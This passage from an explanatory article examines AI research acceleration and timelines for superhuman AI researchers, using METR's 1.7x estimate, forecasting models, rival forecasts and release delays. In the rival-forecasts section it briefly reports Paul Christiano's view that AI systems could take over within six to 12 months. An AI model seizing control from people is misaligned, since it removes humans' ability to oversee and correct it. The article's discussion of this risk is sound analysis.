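At twice the old pace, two years of progress takes 12 months. At three times the pace it takes eight months, and at 1.3 times about 18, so METR's uncertainty alone makes a difference of about ten months.

If the pace keeps rising, the same progress takes less time. Suppose that progress now runs at v times the old pace, and that this pace doubles every d months. The progress made over the next t months, measured in months at the old pace, is

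P = (v × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

With v = 2 and d = 6, the first six months produce about 17 months of progress at the old pace, and 24 months of progress takes about 7.5 months. The table shows the results for larger amounts of progress.

| Progress, measured at the old pace | Steady doubled pace | Pace doubles again every year | Pace doubles again every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |
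| 5 years | 30 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 10 years | 60 months | 26 months | 18 months |

Further acceleration matters most for distant milestones. If SAR is two years away at the old pace, the three assumptions give dates less than five months apart, but the gap is up to three and a half years for a superintelligence ten years away at that pace.

The pace might not keep rising, because research also tends to get harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, but building its successor takes 1.5 times as much work. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the one after that less than seven. In theory, an endless series of generations would finish within four years, though a shortage of chips or data would presumably interrupt it. If each successor takes 2.5 times as much work, the generations take 12, 15 and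 almost 19 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

### From METR's estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get roughly this number is to take 80% of the extra 0.9 in the measured speed of 1.9, which gives 1.72. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their own computer model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

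They stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. If the amount of computing power is fixed, a simple formula is

speed of progress = (researchers' productivity)^a

where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, researchers have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

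Anthropic's staff claimed far more. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This would fit a speed of 1.7 only if a were about 0.21. The polls may be wrong, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer in *When AI builds itself*, but said that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast.

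Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the present speed to a date for SAR. Some extend a recent trend, such as the improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The most elaborate uses their computer model, which produces many possible histories of AI progress from different assumptions about uncertain quantities. They kept only the histories in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and found the median date of SAR among those.

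| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect on research of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
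| Computer model, with only the histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The computer model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for further automation, which several of the simpler methods don't. The model gives later dates if the histories must also show a speed of only 1.2 in May 2026. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would mean the pace doubles about once a year, slower than in most of the histories that match only the November figure.

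The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation levels all come from one company, Anthropic, so a mistake in how it measures its progress could affect several rows of the table. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own improvement through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

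Keeping only the histories that match METR's estimate also assumes that the estimate is correct. When a result is very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may be wrong instead. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that AI was speeding up progress this much, and a 60% chance that METR would report what it did if that were true. If there was also a 10% chance that METR would report the same thing when the true effect was smaller, the chance that the effect is real rises to only 20%. If there was only a 2% chance of such a mistaken report, it rises to 56%. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they hoped to see. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

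### Rival forecasts and their definitions

Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. In a November 2026 podcast that Mowshowitz describes, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, said that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

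Larger groups have given later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. It published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions from anyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

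| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
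| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

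Some of these forecasts could be compatible. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could reach SAR years before such a system existed if AI remained poor at one of those occupations. Metaculus counts a system as general only if it can assemble a complicated model car, so even a superintelligence might not count without a good enough robot.

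The panel's dates also apply only if artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. The panel's overall estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of forecaster. The AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when AI would overtake people at every task, and others when it would do so at every occupation. The median dates were 69 years apart, although they should be similar because occupations are made up of tasks. This suggests that many researchers had no settled view on the timing, and that the medians deserve little weight as exact dates.

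Differing definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. TED-AI would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition or come very close, and the AI Futures authors give it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's panel answered several months before METR's report, and some of its members may have since moved their dates earlier.

Some sceptics doubt the evidence of acceleration itself. Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on a test made of the company's real research tasks. METR's later report on a different company doesn't settle the matter, because it measured well-specified tasks. Deciding what to research is much less well specified, and METR found that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models.

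In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, bigger and better-trained language models will not be enough to reach it. Superintelligence could still arrive early, however, because language models that were very good at AI research might help people find a method that works.

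In the same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was a general intelligence. One can agree with him and still expect SAR in 2027, since a forecast of rapid improvement doesn't depend on present systems being generally intelligent.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Early predictions of superintelligence gave dates that were too early. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity designs still better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. That period ended in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005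 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Who made it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
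| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
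| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay institute's Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, though mathematicians may need several years to validate it. The Riemann proof followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

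Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, so their forecasts were useful to anyone who allowed for some delay.

He attributes his errors partly to the way test scores rise. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and if it keeps doubling at the same rate, it will go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often made predictions halfway between the fast and slow trends. A METR staff member made a similar mistake even later, and wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that forecasts for 2026 made a month earlier were much too conservative.

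Todd was marking his own work, and 18 months is a short period. Most of the predictions he scored were about test results and revenue, which are easy to measure. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So forecasters can badly underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still be about right on how much it changes ordinary life.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. In August, AI Futures estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, where a system better than any human at AI research arrives in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 80% of the story's pace, that would take 36 months, until around April 2028. Three months later, the group estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the story. The two assessments measure different things, so both could be right,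 but the change shows how strongly the group's dates depend on the latest evidence. If METR's next assessment found progress at 1.3 times the story's pace, the group would presumably move its dates earlier.

### Why people might have to wait longer

A forecast of SAR concerns what a company could do internally. The company might tell nobody, so outsiders might learn of it only from a published assessment. METR's review appeared on 5 November, so the public waited nearly four months to learn that the models of 15 July might have crossed a warning threshold. The Metaculus questions, by contrast, require a public announcement, so a secret system would not count until its makers revealed it.

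The public often can't use the newest systems even when it knows about them. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were all unreleased when METR published. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as ordinary customers do. A customer with access to the same model would therefore get much less thinking from it.

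As AI progress accelerates, any fixed release delay leaves the public further behind the best system. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after finishing it. At the original pace, the public would be six months of progress behind. At a steady doubled pace, the gap would be 12 months of progress at the original pace. If the pace started at double and doubled again during those six months, the gap would be about 17 months. The AI available to customers could therefore improve quickly and still fall further behind the best system each year.

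The wait could be much longer than six months if a company released its systems in stages, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A slowdown could also delay later systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

Competition between companies could shorten the wait for a superintelligence to go on sale, but people would still have to decide how far to rely on it. If AI progress had doubled in speed, someone who insisted on a year's track record before taking a system's advice would always be using one that was behind the newest by what used to be two years of progress.
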